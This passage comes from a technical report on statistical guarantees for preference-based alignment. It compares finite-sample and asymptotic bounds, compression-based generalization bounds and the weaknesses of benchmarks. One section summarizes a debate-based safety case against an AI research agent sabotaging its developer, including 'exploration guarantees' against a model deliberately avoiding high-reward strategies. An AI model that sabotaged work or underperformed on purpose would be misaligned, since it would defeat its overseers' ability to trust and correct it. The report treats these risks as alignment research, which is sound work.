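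For smooth losses, the bound on the ranking error grows like the square root of the excess loss. Halving the bound therefore takes four times as many comparisons if the excess loss falls like $1/n$, and sixteen times as many if it falls like $1/\sqrt n$. A developer also can't measure the excess loss from a training run, because nobody knows the lowest loss the model class could reach. The developer has to use a separate finite-sample bound on the excess loss, which brings back all the constants that made the earlier bounds vacuous.

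The statistician Lucien Le Cam wrote in 1986 that limit theorems are "logically devoid of content about what happens at any particular n". He thought they could only suggest methods, and that someone then had to check how well those methods perform. This is the best short argument for judging methods by experiment and using theory as a source of ideas. DPO fits this view well, since a derivation suggested the method and experiments gave people a reason to use it.

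Asymptotic formulas often work, even though Le Cam is right about the logic. *The Puzzle of Asymptotic Argument* proposes treating them as models of finite samples that keep the important features and drop the rest. For example, if 60% of people prefer a response, the normal approximation gives a 2.6% chance that 100 labels fail to show a majority for it, and the exact figure is 2.7%. But such models have a limited range. The classical error formula for a linear score with 4,096 features breaks down at 10,000 comparisons, and limit theorems don't show where the breakdown begins.

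### The long run and the short run

Philosophers have had much the same argument about induction. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Problem of Induction* describes Hans Reichenbach's 1938 defence. Reichenbach accepted David Hume's conclusion that no argument can show an inductive inference to be even probably correct. He claimed only that if the frequency of an event has a limit, projecting the observed frequency into the future will eventually find it. He compared this to a physician who cannot promise that an operation will save a patient but knows that nothing else could.

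The standard objection is that far too many rules pass this test. A rule that adds $1{,}000/n$ to the observed share converges to the true share, but after 10,000 labels on a pair that splits 60 to 40 it typically reports 70%. An estimator that outputs 0% until the trillionth label, and the observed share after that, also passes. Reichenbach replied that the plain rule is simpler and carries the smallest risk. Even if he is right, simplicity and risk are criteria separate from convergence.

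Another objection concerns the resources a method needs. Reichenbach compared induction to casting a net in unknown waters, where trying is better than being certain to catch nothing. As the philosopher Marc Lange points out, that assumes trying has no downside. In alignment, trying can require much more data. The loss that uses only unanimous items needed about 51 times as many items as a method that used every label.

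Lin defends convergence by asking for more of it. Consider whether all ravens are black, assuming that any exception would turn up sooner or later. No method can guarantee the right answer after a fixed number of ravens. A method can, however, guarantee that it reaches the right answer eventually and never gives it up afterwards. Lin calls the second property stability, and together the two properties restrict what a method may conclude today:

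1. Suppose a method answers "not all ravens are black" after seeing only black ravens.
2. If all ravens are black, the method has to switch to "all are black" at some later point, or it would never converge.
3. But the first non-black raven might appear just after that switch. The method's original answer was then correct, and the method abandoned it, which violates stability.

So a method with both properties never outputs "no" when the only evidence is black ravens. Lin's *Modes of Convergence to the Truth* (2022) developed this approach because researchers in statistics and related fields had offered almost no justification for such a familiar inference.

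Statistical problems need a weaker version of stability, because a random sample can always mislead. Lin cites a condition by Konstantin Genin, which requires that the chance of being right never drop much as the sample grows. This condition rules out the trillion-label estimator as a way of finding the majority's choice. If slightly under half of people prefer the first response, the estimator's constant answer of 0% identifies the majority correctly up to the trillionth label, but its chance of being right can then fall to nearly 50%.

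An estimator that tosses a coin until the trillionth label and then follows the majority is still consistent. Its chance of being right stays at 50% until that label and rises afterwards. Stronger forms of convergence can exclude erratic methods but not slow ones, and slowness is the main worry with preference data.

Gerhard Schurz's meta-induction is another reply to the short-run objection, and it gives a numerical bound. It predicts with a weighted average of the available methods, giving more weight to those that have predicted better so far. For a standard version, with errors scored between 0 and 1, the average error after $T$ predictions exceeds that of the best of $K$ methods by at most $\sqrt{\ln K/(2T)}$. With ten methods and 10,000 predictions, that is 1.1 percentage points for any data. Developers do something similar when they compare models on held-out comparisons. The guarantee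 is only relative to the best of the ten methods, which may still be poor, and a method that predicts votes well may still fail to find the highest average reward.

### Deep learning as a precedent

Deep learning theorists have already faced large models that work well without a proof that explains why. Their main tool was uniform convergence, a bound on the gap between training error and true error that holds for every model in a class at once. Deep networks can fit random labels perfectly, so this bound is vacuous for the class of all networks. An obvious remedy is to consider only the networks that training produces.

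*Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning* (Nagarajan and Kolter, 2019) gives examples where uniform convergence fails even when it is applied only to the classifiers that gradient descent produces. Every one of these classifiers has a true error below some small $\epsilon$, but the resulting bound is above $1-\epsilon$.

A linear classifier illustrates the problem. Suppose each example consists of a weak signal and a lot of random noise, and the trained classifier has memorized the noise. On a training example, the signal adds 4 to the correct label's score and the memorized noise adds 32. On a new example, the noise is unrelated and adds almost nothing, so the classifier is still right. Reversing the noise in every training example gives an equally likely dataset, and a classifier trained on it also does well on new examples. But on the original dataset,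 this second classifier gives the correct label a score of $4-32=-28$, so it gets every example wrong. A limit that covers the second classifier on the original dataset has to allow a gap of nearly 100% between its error there and its error on new examples.

The error on the old dataset is far higher than the true error, so the gap is in the harmless direction and the result applies to two-sided bounds, which limit the gap both ways. *Explaining generalization in deep learning* (2021) also cautions that uniform convergence may still work when training includes explicit regularization such as weight decay. Preference training usually includes explicit regularization, such as the penalty for leaving the reference policy. The bounds for DDRO, RDRO and neural reward models all rely on Rademacher complexity, a standard tool of uniform convergence, so part of their looseness may come from the technique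 rather than the methods.

### Bounds from compression

Theorists made more progress by measuring how far they could compress a trained model. If $L$ bits are enough to describe the model, in a code fixed before training, there are at most $2^L$ models of that length. Applying Hoeffding's inequality to all of them at once gives

$$\text{true error}\le\text{training error}+\sqrt{\frac{L\ln2+\ln(1/\delta)}{2n}}$$

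with probability at least $1-\delta$. The number of parameters matters only through $L$.

*Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds for Large Language Models* (Lotfi, Finzi and colleagues, 2023) gave the first informative bounds for pretrained language models by compressing models with nearly a billion parameters. The compression was so severe that the models wrote poor text. *Unlocking Tokens as Data Points for Generalization Bounds on Larger Language Models* (Lotfi, Kuang and Amos, 2024) counted tokens instead of documents as data points. With far more data points, the models needed less compression, and the paper obtained bounds for models as large as LLaMA2-70B.

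*Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better With Scale* (Finzi, Kapoor and colleagues, 2025) gives a typical calculation for a model with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, 20 training tokens per parameter and 3 bits per parameter. The expected loss exceeds the training loss by at most about 1.8 nats per token (a nat is the unit of loss with natural logarithms), so a training loss of about 2 guarantees an expected loss of at most about 3.8. This bound is informative, because random guessing gives a loss of about 11, but it is still loose, because a loss of 3.8 corresponds to a uniform choice among about 45 tokens, compared with about 7 for a loss of 2.

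Qiu, Finzi and colleagues (2026), in *Requential Coding*, found a much shorter code, which needs about 1 bit per parameter. A student model generates candidate training texts, and a teacher model selects the ones the student trains on. The code records only the teacher's selections, which take few bits wherever the two models' predictions agree. By their formula, using the variation in loss that Finzi and colleagues measured in large models, going from 4 bits per parameter to 1 reduces the gap from about 2.1 nats to 0.7. The guarantee covers the student but not the teacher, and only the student's predictions of the next token in text like the training text. It does not guarantee that whole responses are good.

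The result closest to preference training concerns reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, where a program checks each answer. In *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Zhu, Alur and Kang (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter teacher without restrictions, then trained a student to imitate it using a very small set of adjustable parameters, each rounded to one of five values. They covered mathematics, programming, general knowledge and database queries, with 439,000 to 2.5 million prompts. The guaranteed accuracy was 6 to 11 points below the student's measured accuracy and 9 to 51 points above the untrained model's. The student kept 84% to 97% of the teacher's accuracy.

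In three of the four areas, code length loosened the bound by 7 to 8 points. With 456,000 mathematics prompts, this implies a code of about 7,400 bits, less than a kilobyte. The same formula can bound the ranking error of a reward model if the comparisons are independent, and it doesn't assume the Bradley-Terry model. The table shows the bounds it would give, with 95% confidence, at the dataset sizes used in this report.

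| Comparisons | Longest code for a gap of 10 points | Gap with a code of 7,400 bits |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 280 bits | 51 points |
| 100,000 | 2,900 bits | 16 points |
| 40 million | 1.2 million bits | 0.8 points |

Guessing ranks half of pairs correctly, so a guarantee that allows a gap of 51 points is uninformative. A linear score with 4,096 one-bit weights would need about 142,000 comparisons to reduce the gap to 10 points. Ordinary training sets are therefore large enough to give informative guarantees for reward models, provided that a model compressed this heavily still ranks well. Nobody seems to have checked whether it does on human preferences.

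A held-out test gives a tighter guarantee than the compression bounds and takes much less work. With 4,096 fresh prompts and one answer to each, Hoeffding's inequality puts the true accuracy at most 1.9 points below the measured one. Zhu, Alur and Kang use the same fact to show that, for data from a new source, the bound doesn't depend on code length if nobody used the data to choose the model. The compression bounds are more valuable as an explanation of why large models generalize. They also hold for all models at once, so a developer can try any number of training settings without weakening them, whereas using a test set to choose among settings weakens its guarantee.

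### Asymptotic guarantees for debate

The UK AI Security Institute has made the most explicit case for asymptotic guarantees in alignment. In *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025) outline an argument that an AI research agent would not sabotage the work of the company using it. In debate training, two AI systems debate the answer to a question, a human or a model of human judgment picks the winner, and the winning side is rewarded. They use "asymptotic guarantee" to mean an argument that high performance in training implies approximate alignment.

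The limit in this argument is a state of training, not an infinite dataset. Training should approach an equilibrium in which neither debater could gain much by changing its policy. A proof would then have to show that, near any such equilibrium, the system answers wrongly in at most a small fraction $\varepsilon'$ of cases. Buhl and colleagues expect the judges' random errors to average out during training, but the argument requires a bound on systematic errors. Random and systematic errors correspond to noisy and biased labels in preference data.

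Buhl and colleagues do not rely on the limit alone. To cover finite training and use, they ask for:

- signs that further training brings little improvement;
- "exploration guarantees", meaning evidence that the model is not avoiding strategies that would earn a high reward;
- continued training during deployment, in case the model's behaviour changes there;
- a setting in which it takes many bad actions to cause serious harm.

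For the last two they give a bound on the total loss over $T$ decisions, of order

$$\rho k\sqrt T+\rho\,\varepsilon'\,T,$$

where $\rho$ is the largest loss from one decision and $k$ is the number of decisions between updates. Suppose $k$ is 100, $\varepsilon'$ is 1% and the agent makes a million decisions. Ignoring the hidden constant, the delay between updates contributes $100{,}000\rho$ and the remaining errors contribute $10{,}000\rho$. The remaining errors dominate after 100 million decisions, and the bound on the average loss per decision never falls below 1% of $\rho$. This is tolerable only if no single decision can do much damage.

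Buhl and colleagues don't think anyone can make a strong argument of this kind yet. Nobody knows how to get exploration guarantees, and the sketch leaves the evidence for some other claims blank. They also recommend combining the theory with tests of behaviour and studies of model internals. UK AISI's *Computational Complexity Theory*, part of its research agenda, likewise asks for formal guarantees as well as empirical observations.

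This seems a sensible use of a limit theorem, because the theorem is one premise of an argument whose other premises are explicit enough for critics to attack. The DDRO and RDRO papers, by contrast, prove the limit and then report benchmark scores, but do little to connect the two.

### Weaknesses of experiments

Benchmark scores need the same scrutiny as theorems. AlpacaEval has 805 prompts, so a win rate near 50% has a standard error of about 1.8 points. The difference between two methods tested against the same baseline has a standard error of up to 2.5 points, although comparing them prompt by prompt reduces it. SE-POPO's lead of 1.9 points over an earlier exploration method is therefore weak evidence. Detecting a one-point difference with 80% probability, at the usual 5% significance level, could take about 39,000 prompts. These figures leave out the variation between training runs,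 which can be measured only by repeating the training.

Tuning can produce gaps of this size by itself. Suppose a team tries ten settings of a new method on the benchmark and reports the best score. If the settings are equally good and their errors are independent, the best score will be about 2.7 points too high on average, while the score of a baseline run once with default settings will have no such bias. In practice the inflation is smaller, because the team tests every setting on the same prompts and the errors are therefore partly shared.

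Using more evaluation prompts reduces random error but not the bias of an AI judge. About 130 comparisons would be enough to distinguish Mohri and Zhong's 58.5% win rate against DPO from an even split. But two equally good models would produce the same figure if the judge decided 17% of comparisons purely by a trait that only one model's answers had, such as greater length. An evaluation can thus be inconsistent in the same sense as a training method. If the judge and the labelling model share a bias, training on those labels will appear to improve the model even if it doesn't.

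Failures can also be too rare for a benchmark to detect. If a model has no dangerous failures on 805 prompts, its true failure rate could still be as high as 0.37% (at 95% confidence), or about 3,700 per million responses. Showing at the same confidence that the rate is below one in a million would take about 3 million prompts that represent real use, with no failures.

The theorems do not fill this gap, because nearly all of them bound only an average error, and an average of 1% may consist of harmless slips or of serious failures on a few topics. Buhl and colleagues therefore assume that every remaining error is as harmful as possible and restrict what the system can do. This is more cautious than relying on a low average, and it works without knowing where the errors are.

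### Tests for a guarantee

A developer can start by checking that the theorem covers the loss in the training code. DDRO's theorem does not, because DDRO trains with a loss that was altered to keep training stable. A simple check is to minimize the actual loss by hand for two responses, assuming unlimited data, and compare the result with the stated target. The theorem's assumptions about who wrote the responses and how the developer paired them matter just as much.

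Some assumptions about people and models are easy to test. If 60% of people prefer $a$ to $b$ and 60% prefer $b$ to $c$, the Bradley-Terry model predicts that 69% prefer $a$ to $c$. About 600 labels on each of the three pairs would usually be enough to tell 69% from 60%. The developer can make other assumptions true, for instance by sampling all responses from the reference policy. But nobody can check how well a dataset covers the best policy without knowing that policy, or confirm that a score is smooth in 4,096 dimensions. A guarantee that relies on assumptions nobody can check is conditional, however good its constants are.

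The bound also has to beat the trivial one at the real dataset size, so a bound with any unspecified constant $C$ fails until someone works out its value. The trivial bound is 50% for ranking error and the reference policy's own performance for a trained policy. A stricter standard is the guarantee that a held-out test of the same cost would give. Few training-time bounds would meet it, so theory is most useful where a held-out test is impossible, for example when the target is an average reward that anonymous votes do not reveal.

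Finally, a theory deserves more trust when later observations confirm its predictions, especially predictions that rival explanations would not make. Better results with more data are weak evidence, because every account predicts them. The gains from on-policy data fit the theory of coverage, but they also fit the simpler idea that fresh data are better than old data. Mohri and Zhong argued for margins after experiments had shown that margins help. They also make the riskier claim that squared and cubic hinge losses should have better guarantees than DPO's logistic loss for models with limited capacity. Training small adapters of several sizes with each loss would show whether better guarantees correspond to better performance.

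Qiu and colleagues' bound does better on this test. It improves with model size, as the measured loss does. When a model trains repeatedly on the same 100 million tokens, the bound is best after about one pass and then gets worse. It is still too loose to predict the loss itself.

The consistency claim for response times has the best record. Its main prediction, that only the Bradley-Terry estimate's error would level off, held in samples of up to 5,000 real choices.
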